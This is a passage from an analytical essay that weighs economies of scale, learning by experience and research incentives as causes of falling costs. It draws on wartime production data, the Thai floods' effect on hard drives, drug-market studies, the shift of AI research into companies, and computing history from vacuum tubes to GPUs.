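Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally, as does the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022). That is fair as an average, but the values in the last column vary a lot. When they left time out of one analysis of the labour data, they got the 20% drop per doubling that Wright had reported for aircraft. Across the full range of munitions, the drop was about 4% once they allowed for time.

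The labour figures probably exaggerate how fast total costs fell. Most are for aircraft, which were improving unusually quickly, and they leave out the cost of machinery, which factories were adding on a large scale. The time trend in these data is a fall of 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year. That is far too fast for general technological progress alone, so some of it probably came from the new machines.

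The contract-price result is the weakest. It isn't statistically significant once the equation includes time, and the effect of experience disappears if each branch can have its own time trend. The uncertainty is large enough, though, that the original estimate could still be right.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows exactly how much experience factories had before the war. For aircraft, Lafond and colleagues estimated that American firms built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it. They therefore credited each model with earlier experience equal to 20% of its wartime production, even if the design was new. Other assumptions tend to give time a larger share, but the researchers could not raise it above about 70% without using implausible numbers.

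Not every wartime study concludes that experience lowers costs. At Boeing's Seattle plant, which made the B-17 bomber, Mishina found that productivity stopped growing when Boeing scaled back production, and rejected cumulative production as the cause of lower costs. Lafond and colleagues say Mishina's finding doesn't hold across their much larger sample, which seems a good reason not to generalise from Seattle.

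The result is less favourable to economies of scale in the narrow sense. Once the equation included experience and time, making more units in a given month had almost no effect on cost. This would be a serious problem for the economies-of-scale explanation if chips were like bombers, but chips have fixed costs, such as design, that labour hours don't include. Spreading those costs over more units saves money regardless of any learning curve.

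"Experience" in this study can also include research, if firms do more of it on the products they make most. The clearest evidence for practice itself comes from a car plant that Levitt, List and Syverson studied in its first year after a major redesign. Clancy recounts that defects fell quickly at first and then more slowly, as a learning curve predicts. The production technology hardly changed that year, so outside inventions can't explain much of the improvement. Workers noticed, for example, that two neighbouring parts sometimes fitted badly, traced the fault to a moulded component, and adjusted the chemistry of the plastic. A second group of workers started midway through the year and, after a week of training, matched the first group's defect rate on their first full day. The plant's procedures had therefore improved, as well as the skill of individual workers.

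This suggests that the learning rate for chips, about 20% per doubling, is an upper estimate of how much volume lowers costs through experience, if the studies behind it have not fully separated experience from time. If half of that improvement would have happened anyway, each doubling would lower costs by about 11%. However, the wartime shares may not carry over to chips. Boeing froze the B-17's basic design after building 134 of nearly 7,000 planes, and practice should help most when fixed designs are mass-produced. Chip makers keep replacing their designs and processes.

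### Improvement before production

*Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly while there was no commercial production. The gains can't have come from experience in commercial factories. They came from deliberate research, which created new materials, changed production processes and made features smaller.

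Funk later wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that new materials had enabled most of the rapid improvements. For computer chips, though, smaller features matter most.

This is good evidence that volume isn't necessary for improvement. We can't use it to estimate how much of the improvement in an ordinary industry comes from research, because Funk and Magee looked for technologies that had improved without commercial production. It also doesn't show that researchers were indifferent to the market. A company may pay for ten years of research because it expects to sell millions of units afterwards, in which case the market-size effect operates before there are any sales.

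A laboratory device can also improve for years without becoming a cheap product. Ball (2015), in *From academic discovery to industrial applications*, points out that most promising leads in materials science never become successful products, sometimes because they cost too much. A sample that works well in a laboratory may need rare ingredients or hours of a skilled technician's time, and nobody has to solve these problems until someone wants large quantities.

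A speaker at a workshop of the US National Academies reported that the cost of solar panels in Japan fell only marginally during the basic research phase, and fell rapidly only once there was substantial funding for applied research. That counts against relying on basic research, but it does little to show that volume lowers costs, since applied research is still research. The speaker's better evidence for volume was that larger production runs and larger factories had helped to lower the cost of other renewable technologies.

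He also pointed out that American and French nuclear reactors and the Lockheed TriStar airliner became more expensive as companies built more of them. Lists of successful learning curves tend to leave out such cases. As Clancy notes, a technology that never gets cheap usually never finds a mass market, and people forget about it. The technologies that survive are mostly ones whose costs fell as their sales grew.

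### Hard drives after the Thai floods

If losing production set a technology back permanently, that would be strong evidence for experience effects. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives hard drives as an example. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit an area with about a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing capacity. Shipments did not recover until September 2012.

Branwen bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51 in March 2011. In the essay's reading of Kryder's law, prices halve every year, so a similar drive should have cost about $25 a year later, but it cost $100. Branwen then predicted that if prices resumed halving from this higher level, a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014. A dollar actually bought 33 gigabytes by then.

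The argument for experience effects assumes that research continued during the floods. If research sets the pace, drive makers should have had a backlog of improvements ready when their factories reopened, and prices should have fallen unusually fast until they returned to the old trend. That never happened, so perhaps the industry had lost experience that it could gain only through production.

Part of the gap comes from assuming that prices had been falling by 50% a year, which is too steep. Backblaze, an online backup company that buys drives in bulk, paid 45% less per gigabyte in January 2011 than in January 2009, a fall of about 26% a year. But prices later fell more slowly than even this rate. Backblaze was paying about 4 cents per gigabyte just before the floods. At its earlier rate of decline, it would have been paying less than 1 cent by January 2017, but it was paying about 3 cents.

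The more serious problem is that a learning curve predicts far less damage than this. If the industry lost a quarter of its output for eleven months, it lost a little under a quarter of a year's production. If output had been growing by 40% a year, all the drives ever made would add up to about three years of current production, so the floods would have reduced that total by less than 8%. Even if costs fell by 37% with each doubling of the total, as in the earlier example, drives would be only about 5% more expensive than otherwise. If output had been growing more slowly, past production would be larger relative to current production, and the effect would be smaller still.

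Mergers are a better explanation for at least some of the high prices. As Branwen acknowledges, the industry had gone from scores of manufacturers to three, which had less reason to undercut one another. In the pricing model Irwin and Klenow used for memory chips, going from ten equal firms to three raises prices by about 16%. That one-time increase wouldn't explain years of slower improvement, though, unless weaker competition also made the manufacturers less eager to improve their drives.

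Physical limits could explain the slower improvement. A hard drive stores data in magnetic grains, and if the grains are too small, ordinary heat can flip them and erase the data. Manufacturers needed new recording methods to fit much more data onto each disk. Backblaze's purchases fit this explanation. In 2011, 3-terabyte drives took a few months after their introduction to become cheaper per gigabyte than 2-terabyte drives. In 2017, 6-terabyte drives had been on sale for at least three years and still cost more per gigabyte than 4-terabyte drives.

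Backblaze wondered whether customers had decided that 4 terabytes was enough, and so weren't buying larger drives in the quantities needed to bring down the cost. It had earlier suggested that people were switching from desktops and laptops to tablets, which don't contain hard drives. If so, volume did matter, but through weak demand rather than experience lost in the floods.

The floods caused the price spike of 2011 and 2012, but they are unlikely to have caused the slow improvement that continued until 2017, nearly five years after shipments had recovered. Retail prices can't show whether manufacturers' costs had stopped falling or their profits had grown, so the hard-drive case is much weaker evidence for experience effects than the wartime data.

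## What changes when research moves from universities to companies

The incentive explanation, unlike the economies-of-scale one, depends on who does the research. The Bayesian Investor Blog claims that companies have more reason than universities to "focus on questions that matter". This is plausible but hard to test, because companies also have more money and tend to hire people who were already doing well.

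### What universities and companies reward

Universities judge researchers largely by their publications, and a paper normally has to contain something new. Hiring committees and thesis examiners also want to know what each person contributed. A company cares more about whether it can use or sell the result, so an old idea that works is as useful to it as a new one.

Moving research from universities to companies affects which problems people choose. Suppose a speech-recognition program gets 10% of words wrong, and twenty well-known adjustments would each remove 5% of the remaining errors. Together they would cut the error rate to about 3.6% (10% × 0.95^20). None of them would make a strong paper, so a young academic who spent two years on them would be risking their career, but a company with millions of users would gladly pay for the work.

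The company would probably also assign more people to the project. When ten academics write a paper together, they have to share the credit, and any doctoral students among them still need a contribution of their own. A company's employees get their salaries regardless of whose name comes first. The company can also hire engineers who never publish, which matters for large models because chips fail during long training runs and someone has to restart the run.

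Universities probably undervalue engineering. Google and Facebook created TensorFlow and PyTorch, the most popular software packages for building neural networks, and academics use them widely. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay on the diversity of AI methods, credits company teams with building robust tools and recommends stronger incentives for academics to do the same.

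It's less clear whether companies or universities persist longer with one method. A company that earns money from a method can keep a large team improving it for years, but it can also cancel the project when the product fails. A tenured professor can keep working on an unpopular idea for decades, as some did with neural networks. According to the OECD essay, many of the ideas behind recent advances came from universities and public laboratories. The incentive argument is therefore stronger for improvements to working methods than for the discovery of new ones.

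The publication record roughly fits this. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared papers from the two sectors over 25 years. Teams made up only of company researchers were several times more likely to produce state-of-the-art models, and their papers were more likely to be highly cited. Purely academic teams wrote most of the papers, and each of their papers was several times more likely to be unconventional. Papers from mixed teams had the most impact but were less novel than the purely academic ones.

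The differences in impact and novelty remained after Liang and colleagues adjusted for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige. They did not adjust for compute, though, and a team with more chips has a better chance of building a state-of-the-art model regardless of what its employer rewards.

### Directed technical change

Incentives also affect which technologies companies try to improve. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical air conditioner sold at Sears became much cheaper but hardly more energy-efficient. In the 1980s, its cost barely changed, while its efficiency improved greatly. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, who found this pattern, attributed the switch to higher energy prices (cited in Acemoglu and Linn, *Market Size in Innovation*, 2004).

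Economists call this directed technical change, and Daron Acemoglu developed much of the modern theory. Companies decide what to research as well as how much, and in the theory two effects influence what they choose. The price effect encourages research on technologies that produce or save something expensive. The market-size effect encourages research on technologies that many people will buy. The two effects can conflict, since a scarce good has a high price but few users.

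Acemoglu and Linn set out the market-size effect in a simple model of drug research. In slightly simplified notation, M is yearly spending on one kind of drug, m is the share of it that the leading company keeps as profit, and r is the interest rate. New and better drugs arrive at a rate of n per year, and each one takes the whole market from the last. Owning the leading drug is therefore worth

V = mM / (r + n)

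A faster arrival of new drugs makes V smaller, because the owner can expect to lose the market sooner. If a dollar of research produces δ new drugs on average, companies will keep entering the field until a dollar of research brings in only a dollar, so δV = 1. Putting the two together gives

n = δmM − r

Suppose spending on a drug is $1 billion a year, the leading company keeps 20% as profit, the interest rate is 5%, and a new drug takes $1 billion of research on average. Then n is 0.15, or one new drug every six or seven years. If spending on the drug doubles, n rises to 0.35, or one about every three years.

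This is hard to check against real sales, because a better drug also creates a bigger market. Acemoglu and Linn got around the problem by using changes in market size that came from the ageing of the American population rather than from laboratory discoveries. As the baby boomers reached middle age, the market for drugs that mostly young people take shrank, and the market for those that middle-aged people take grew.

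They divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and calculated a potential market for each:

potential market = sum over age groups of (share of income spent on the drug × the group's total income)

The spending shares came from a survey of about 28,000 people a year from 1996 to 1998. Acemoglu and Linn held these shares fixed, so the potential market changed only when the size or income of an age group changed. They compared the potential market with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1970 and 2000. They compared each category with its own history and removed changes common to all categories, such as a slowdown at the agency.

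When a drug category's potential market grew by 1%, the number of new drugs in it rose by about 6%. Many of these were generics (copies of drugs whose patents have expired), and without them the increase was about 4%. The number of drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market rose by 4% to 6%. The results held when Acemoglu and Linn adjusted for other influences, including advances in biotechnology.

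Acemoglu and Linn offer an explanation for the suspiciously large effect, which is four to six times the size of its cause. A 1% rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4% in the actual market, so the number of genuinely new drugs grew roughly in line with actual spending. But new drugs may themselves increase spending, so this explanation brings back a problem that their design otherwise avoids. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Acemoglu and Linn also point out that the extra drugs may be less useful than average.

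The number of drugs with new ingredients responded to the size of the market at the time and five years later. Because a drug can take 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, Acemoglu and Linn conclude that companies respond to the markets they expect in 10 to 20 years. An AI company could likewise pay for research long before it has many customers.

### One market, two effects

Research is a fixed cost, like a chip design, so the market-size effect uses much the same arithmetic as economies of scale.

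Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year from an AI service, and a $50 million research project would increase that by 1%. The project would bring in $10 million a year and take five years to pay for itself. If the service earned $10 billion a year, the same project would pay for itself in six months. Serving ten times as many customers would also take roughly ten times as many chips, which would cut the design cost per chip by about 90%. So a growing market would bring both cheaper chips and more research.

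Drug research helps separate the two effects, because an ageing population doesn't make laboratory equipment any cheaper for researchers who study the diseases of middle age. The extra drugs for those diseases are therefore good evidence that a market can speed up research through the profit motive alone. AI offers the opposite case, in which gamers gave chip makers a large market without giving anyone much reason to study neural networks.

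The drug study doesn't support Hall's claim that research goes better in companies than in universities, though. Its model contains only profit-seeking companies and explains why they work on one drug and not another.

In the formula, research increases when the market M grows, and also when δ rises, meaning that a dollar of research achieves more than before. If neural networks suddenly began to work, companies would hire more AI researchers even if the market stayed the same. Progress in AI could therefore have caused research to move from universities to companies.

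### How far research has moved

In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) measured the shift of AI research from universities to companies until about 2021. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who went to companies rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), companies had the leading model, alone or with a university, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% from 2020 on.

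Companies still lead in building models. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Universities produced one on their own, and five came from collaborations between the two.

But the flow of new researchers has partly reversed. Stanford HAI's *Education* (2026), another chapter of the index, gives survey counts of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. The last column below is the share who joined companies, out of those who took jobs in companies, universities or government.

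| Year | To companies | To universities | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 63% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 67% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

Companies hired about as many new PhDs in 2024 as in 2022, while the number going to universities nearly doubled. (The chapter's summary calls the company share flat, but its own figures show a fall of 12 percentage points.)

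Companies have also become less visible in the research literature. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that their share of papers at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. Stanford HAI counts 19 company papers among the 100 most cited of 2022 and six among the 100 most cited of 2024. Developers released 95 notable models in 2025, 80 of them without the training code.

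Companies now publish less of their research, as we would expect from the incentive mechanism once AI became a valuable product, since publishing a method helps competitors. Papers are therefore an increasingly poor measure of what company researchers achieve.

### Did the new incentives cause the progress?

The dates in the table are further evidence that the move came too late to have started the acceleration. From 2010 to 2015, companies hired between 64 and 101 new AI PhDs a year, with no clear upward trend. The companies' share rose mainly because universities hired fewer. The number hired by companies jumped only in 2016, four years after AlexNet. The survey numbers are small and leave out experienced researchers, whom companies had also been recruiting. Still, the timing suggests that many people moved because deep learning had begun to work.

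Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, traced the careers of 60,701 AI researchers, about 8% of whom had moved from universities to companies. Those who moved had the highest publication totals and the most citations per paper of any group. Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest that companies may have been "cherry picking" established researchers and rising stars. If so, company research would look better than university research even if moving did not change anyone's work.

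Following the same people over time avoids part of this problem. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, a 2026 review, describes a later study by Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) that covers 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers. The longer researchers spent in industry, the less novel, less cited and less disruptive their papers became. Disruptiveness measures the extent to which later work cites a paper without citing what came before it.

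Liang and colleagues found that company papers get more attention. Both findings can be true if companies hire highly cited people whose papers then become more ordinary. Some decline is likely even if incentives don't change, because companies tend to recruit people after unusually successful years. But a researcher who is no longer rewarded for papers has less reason to write good ones. The Chicago study also found a change in output, from papers to patents, but we can't tell from either study whether AI improved faster as a result.

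The other difficulty is that companies have more resources. In 2021, their image-recognition models were 29 times as large as academic ones on average. In Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, Thompson says universities can't easily specialise in the cheaper part of AI research, the way they do in drug development. Academics can look for a new drug target and leave the expensive trials to companies, but anyone who wants to add a feature to a system like ChatGPT has to build on the whole model.

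*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers in the United States, mostly in June 2022, and found that they saw talent as a greater constraint on their work than compute. For their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first, and about a fifth would buy compute first. They also abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

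Academics and company researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most compute-intensive projects, although the academics may have had slower GPUs. Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

These answers are evidence against the idea that a shortage of chips held back most academic research. They are much weaker evidence about the largest models, which few of the respondents were building. The heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough of it, and were more likely to call it an important factor in leaving academia. People also adapt to the compute they have, and one respondent reported deliberately choosing projects that a lack of compute wouldn't block. The sample may not be typical, since Gelles and colleagues received 533 full or partial responses after collecting about 31,000 email addresses.

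Compute had the most support when respondents were asked about the whole field, with 59% strongly agreeing that it had driven the past decade's progress, compared with 47% for data, 32% for the number of researchers and 31% for better algorithms. For the next decade, algorithms came first at 53%, and compute fell to 40%. The survey's five possible causes did not include a change in what employers reward, so its results can't be used to rank Hall's explanation against the others.

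### Do companies narrow the field?

Critics of the move worry that companies concentrate on too few methods. This concentration is partly the same persistence that is an advantage under the incentive explanation. The theory of directed technical change also predicts it, since companies work on what they expect to sell. Acemoglu and Linn mention malaria, which gets too little drug research because many of the people who need the drugs can't pay much.

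The main evidence comes from Klinger and colleagues (2020), whose work the OECD essay summarises. They used the abstracts of about 100,000 AI papers to measure how widely research was spread across topics. Diversity grew from the late 2000s, levelled off in the mid-2010s and then began to fall, even as the number of papers grew rapidly.

Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities, even after adjusting for how much each organisation published and when. They did more work on computationally intensive deep learning and on applications in search, social media and advertising, and less on health and AI's effects on society. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a review of how scientific norms in AI have changed, cites other work with similar conclusions.

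Companies may also influence academics. Company papers attract more citations than others on the same topics, and Ahmed told Eastwood that young researchers are likely to follow the benchmarks that companies set. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry-funded papers cite newer work and increasingly cite one another, although this preference is only about 2%.

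None of this shows that companies caused the narrowing, and Klinger and colleagues make no causal claim. Universities also follow trends. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, for example, had less diverse AI research than their size would suggest. Their frequent collaboration with companies could explain this, but their researchers may also have seen that deep learning was working.

The OECD essay concedes that concentration might be efficient, because fewer people waste time on dead ends, but it recommends continuing research on alternatives in case deep learning reaches its limits. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with an older technique for searching through possible moves, and a narrower field would have fewer such techniques to combine. Thompson shares some of the worries about narrowing, but told Eastwood that company research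 brings "cheaper and better products and services".

Both arguments are reasonable, and the publication data can't show which is right, because nobody knows what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same money. Deep learning has advanced much further since 2020 than many of its critics expected, so the concentration has probably sped up progress so far.

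## Computers: mass-market parts against specialised machines

Computer builders have often had to choose between a cheap part that other customers buy in huge numbers and an expensive one designed for the job. The cheap part has usually won eventually. Some of these contests help separate the two explanations, because production volumes grew enormously while researchers stayed with the same kinds of employer. Lisp machines, a line of computers for AI research, provide the opposite case, in which the designers moved from a university into companies but the machines never reached a mass market.

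### The 6J6 tube

The Institute for Advanced Study, a research institute in Princeton, built its computer mostly with money from the US armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission. The computer's main component, the 6J6 vacuum tube, already had a market created by wartime electronics. Of the machine's 3,474 tubes, 1,979 were 6J6s, according to a history by George Dyson quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*.

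In the engineers' test of eighty 6J6s, all six failures came within the first ten days. The other 74 tubes then ran for about 115 days, or roughly 200,000 tube-hours in total, without a failure. If tubes had been failing more often than once in 68,000 hours, the chance of such a good result would have been below 5% (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a computer with 1,979 of them would have one failure every 34 hours. So the test showed that 6J6s were reliable enough for a research computer, as long as somebody ran each tube for a few days first to weed out the bad ones. The test didn't include premium tubes, so the only evidence that they were worse is the chief engineer's experience with other types.

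The machine did prove usable. Estrin (1953), in *Automatic Computing Machinery*, reports that it began operating in June 1952 and that, after the engineers had spent much of the first year strengthening weak points, it could run for long periods without interruption.

Some computer builders distrusted mass-market tubes. IBM used the 6J6 in its 604 calculator but also set up a plant in Poughkeepsie to develop special computer tubes at a much higher cost. MIT's Whirlwind computer also needed longer-lasting tubes. History of Information's *More Reliable Vacuum Tubes Designed for Digital Circuits are Produced* traces the tubes' short life largely to silicon, which formed an unwanted layer inside the cathode. This layer grew fastest when tubes stayed hot without carrying current, which is common in computers but rare in radios.

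Mass production had therefore fixed the faults that most customers noticed, but left one that mattered mainly to computer builders. The 6J6 is good evidence that high-volume production can improve quality without a change in incentives, but only in the ways the mass market wants.

### Early integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts several transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Nearly all modern chips are integrated circuits. *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a mid-1960s report by the US Air Force Systems Command, credits their birth and rapid growth to good policy at the Department of Defense and good management by the Air Force, with a "spirited response" from industry.

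The Air Force has a better claim to credit for the growth of the integrated circuit industry than for the invention itself. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working circuit in 1958 without government funding, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out a version suited to mass production the next year. The armed forces were paying for other approaches at the time, including $26 million for an Army programme that packed separate components into small modules. But Texas Instruments knew that the military wanted smaller electronics, and apparently had only military customers in mind. This is an example of the market-size effect, because the prospect of military sales encouraged the research before any sales had been made.

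The first integrated circuits were expensive. In 1961 Fairchild charged $120 each for flip-flops, circuits that store one bit, when customers bought a few to evaluate. In *For Designers* (1961), Noyce told Electronic Design that a conventional version cost about the same. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers.

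Two government agencies then created a market for integrated circuits, which private buyers had not done. In 1962 NASA chose the circuits for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for its Minuteman II missile. Slomovic's sales figures, split below between the government and everyone else, show how quickly other buyers followed. The economist John Tilton estimated the split for the first three years.

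| Year | Sales to US government ($ million) | Sales to other customers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

(Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) puts the military share for 1964 at only 65%. It may have averaged over companies of different sizes, or counted NASA separately.)

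Apollo used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1962*. At those prices, the circuits cost $4 million to $6 million in total, and the 4,000 in each computer cost about $100,000. By 1965 Minuteman II had become the bigger customer, with its main electronics contractor buying $16 million worth of circuits, about a fifth of all sales.

The Apollo engineers also got more benefit from their modest order by using a single type of circuit for all the computer's logic. This was the NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 0 and can be combined to build any logical function. Eldon Hall (1965), in *A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits*, explains that using one circuit let the project buy in high volume from several suppliers, so it could develop and prove the gate's reliability quickly. The NOR gate was also the only integrated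 circuit available in large quantities when they chose it. The design needed a few more gates than a mixture of circuits would have, and may have been more sensitive to electrical noise, but the engineers thought the benefits outweighed these drawbacks.

Tilton's figures show the average price of a circuit falling from $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968. Dividing each year's sales by its average price gives about 80,000 circuits for 1962 and a running total of about 244 million by the end of 1968. The total therefore doubled between eleven and twelve times, and the price fell by about 23% with each doubling, close to what later studies found for memory chips. As with other learning curves, some of this fall would probably have happened over time anyway, and some of it came from competition. But circuits also contained more components in 1968 than in 1962, so the price per component fell faster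 than the price per circuit.

The case is valuable because the orders came before the low prices. NASA and the Air Force cared about weight and reliability and were willing to pay for them, much like the armed forces in the Second World War. A few hundred thousand circuits were enough to get the industry started. Slomovic adds that the military's policy of having a second supplier for each part spread know-how between companies.

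It is harder to say what would have happened without the government. Slomovic considers the argument that government money brought the industry forward by only a few years, because telephone and computer companies would have needed such circuits eventually. This seems plausible because private purchases rose from almost nothing in 1963 to $197 million in 1968, although they might have risen more slowly at $50 a circuit.

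### Killer micros

In 1989 Eugene Brooks, a computer scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave a conference talk called "Attack of the Killer Micros". The micros were microprocessors, which fit a computer's central processor on a single chip. Brooks claimed that these cheap chips would destroy the market for the supercomputers that laboratories like his were buying.

Most of those supercomputers were vector machines, which apply one operation to a whole list of numbers at a time. This suits weather forecasts and simulations of nuclear weapons, where the same equations apply at every point in a grid. The best-known vector machine, the Cray-1 of 1976, cost $5 million to $8 million, and Cray Research sold just over eighty, so each buyer had to cover more than 1% of its design cost.

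The bigger problem for a specialised machine is how long its lead lasts. Suppose it is A times as fast as a mass-market machine at the same price, and mass-market machines double in speed every D years. If the specialised design stays the same, its lead lasts for

T = D × log2(A)

If mass-market parts double in performance every 18 months, a specialised machine's tenfold lead lasts about five years. A twentyfold lead lasts only 18 months longer. The designers must also finish the machine before the lead runs out, and Hooker says a new chip typically takes two to three years to develop. Specialised machines can improve too, but their makers have far fewer sales to pay for the next design.

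Brooks was mostly right. In 1997 the fastest supercomputer was ASCI Red, which Intel had built for Sandia National Laboratories from thousands of Pentium Pro processors, a type it also sold for desktop computers. The US government paid for ASCI Red, as it had for many Crays, but the processors were cheap because businesses and home users bought so many of them. Researchers' incentives don't explain the change, because the users of these machines were still government scientists working on much the same problems.

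The end of the Cold War is a possible alternative explanation, since it reduced the military budgets that supercomputer makers depended on. It can explain why laboratories bought fewer supercomputers, but not why the new ones used PC chips. Vector machines also survived. Japan's Earth Simulator, built from custom vector processors, was the world's fastest computer from 2002 to 2004, so a government willing to pay enough could still beat mass-market parts for a while.

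Before scientists could use the cheap chips for large calculations, someone had to work out how to divide the work among thousands of them and make the connections between them fast enough. Researchers at Caltech had started on this in the early 1980s by joining 64 ordinary Intel processors into one machine, the Cosmic Cube. Public money funded much of the research on using processors together, although PC buyers paid for the processors themselves.

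PCs also displaced workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers and film studios used. Evans, in *Disrupting mobile*, argues that PCs first found a much larger group of new customers instead of taking those of the workstation makers. Ten or twenty years later, he argues, the PC industry was investing so much that Sun and Silicon Graphics could not keep up. Evans gives no investment figures, but Silicon Graphics's history supports the argument. In 1999 it brought out workstations with Intel processors and Microsoft Windows, and it later went bankrupt twice.

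Silicon Graphics lost its lead partly because of cheaper manufacturing, but the larger market also attracted talent. Several of the company's engineers had left to found 3dfx, an early maker of graphics chips for games. Volume and research effort are therefore harder to separate for workstations than for ASCI Red. Replacing older machines can also be very slow. Evans notes that IBM's installed base of mainframes, the large central computers that came before PCs, was still growing in the 2000s.

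### Lisp machines

Lisp was the main programming language of AI research from the 1960s to the 1980s. A Lisp program handles numbers, words and lists in the same way, so the computer has to keep checking the type of each item. On an ordinary processor of the time, each check took extra instructions. A Lisp machine stored a few extra bits with every item to mark its type, and the hardware checked them during the calculation.

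Researchers at MIT's AI laboratory built the first Lisp machines in the 1970s with money from the defence research agency DARPA. Around 1980 many of them left for two new companies, Lisp Machines Inc. and Symbolics. Xerox and Texas Instruments also sold Lisp machines. In 1983 Symbolics introduced its best-known model, the 3600, which cost around $100,000.

The special hardware ran Lisp faster. In Richard Gabriel's 1985 survey of Lisp systems, the 3600 took about 0.6 seconds to run Tak, a small test program, while a VAX-11/780, a popular general-purpose computer, took about 1.8 seconds. Tak is a narrow test because it does little except subtract numbers and call itself. If ordinary machines double in speed every two years, a threefold lead lasts just over three years.

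That estimate is close to what happened. In 1987 Sun introduced the Sun-4, a workstation that ran ordinary programs roughly ten times as fast as the VAX. By then companies such as Lucid and Franz were selling versions of Lisp that ran well on general-purpose machines. Sun's SPARCstation 1, introduced in 1989, was slightly faster than the Sun-4 and started at about $9,000. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics did in 1993.

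By 1988, all the manufacturers together had sold perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines. The PC industry was selling more than ten million computers a year, or about 7,000 every six hours.

A rival explanation is that the companies failed because they lost their customers. Many customers had bought Lisp machines to develop expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and gave foolish answers outside their narrow subjects, and many customers lost interest in the late 1980s. DARPA also cut its spending on AI.

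Demand for expert systems collapsed, which would have hurt sales of even a very cheap Lisp machine. But lost demand alone doesn't explain why many of the remaining users moved to Lisp on workstations and others gave up Lisp. NASA's Johnson Space Center started writing an expert-system tool called CLIPS in the C language in 1985, partly because Lisp tools and the hardware for them cost so much. Dan Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, later gave several reasons for its failure, including poor management and the difficulty of keeping up with workstation makers, who could use the ever faster and cheaper processors of companies like Intel and Motorola.

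Lisp machines are also a problem for the incentive explanation. Around 1980, some of the world's best AI programmers left a university for companies that had to sell working products, with support from venture capital and military contracts. J. Storrs Hall expected this kind of move to speed up AI, but the companies had a few good years and there was no lasting acceleration. I think this is largely because the programmers were working on the wrong methods, and no incentive would have made expert systems into a general form of intelligence. But if so, incentives need a method worth improving before they can speed up progress.

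Thinking Machines, another company with MIT roots, failed in a similar way. Its Connection Machine used up to 65,536 very simple processors at once. Hooker reports that the company went bankrupt after its initial DARPA funding ran out. Research money could pay for an unusual computer, but not for the steady series of improved models that a large market pays for.

### From games to neural networks

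Nvidia, founded in 1993, grew by selling graphics chips to PC gamers. Even in the financial year that ended in January 2016, more than three years after AlexNet, gaming brought in 56% of its revenue and data centres only about 7%. Gamers therefore provided the sales volume, and their purchases paid for most of the research on the chips. The revenue shares are very different now.

GPUs, the graphics chips made for gamers, happened to suit neural networks. To draw a scene, a GPU runs the same short program for each of a million or more pixels, most of which don't depend on one another. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices gives a million results. Each takes 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions, and can be calculated independently of the others. A chip with hundreds of simple processors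 can therefore work on hundreds of results at once.

In 2004 Oh and Jung, in South Korea, ran a neural network about twenty times as fast on a gaming card from ATI, Nvidia's main rival, as on an ordinary processor. In 2006 Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft used a GPU to train networks for reading documents three to four times as fast. These researchers had to express their calculations as graphics operations, for example by storing the network's numbers as the colours of an image. The first experiments came from both universities and companies, without a chip maker's help.

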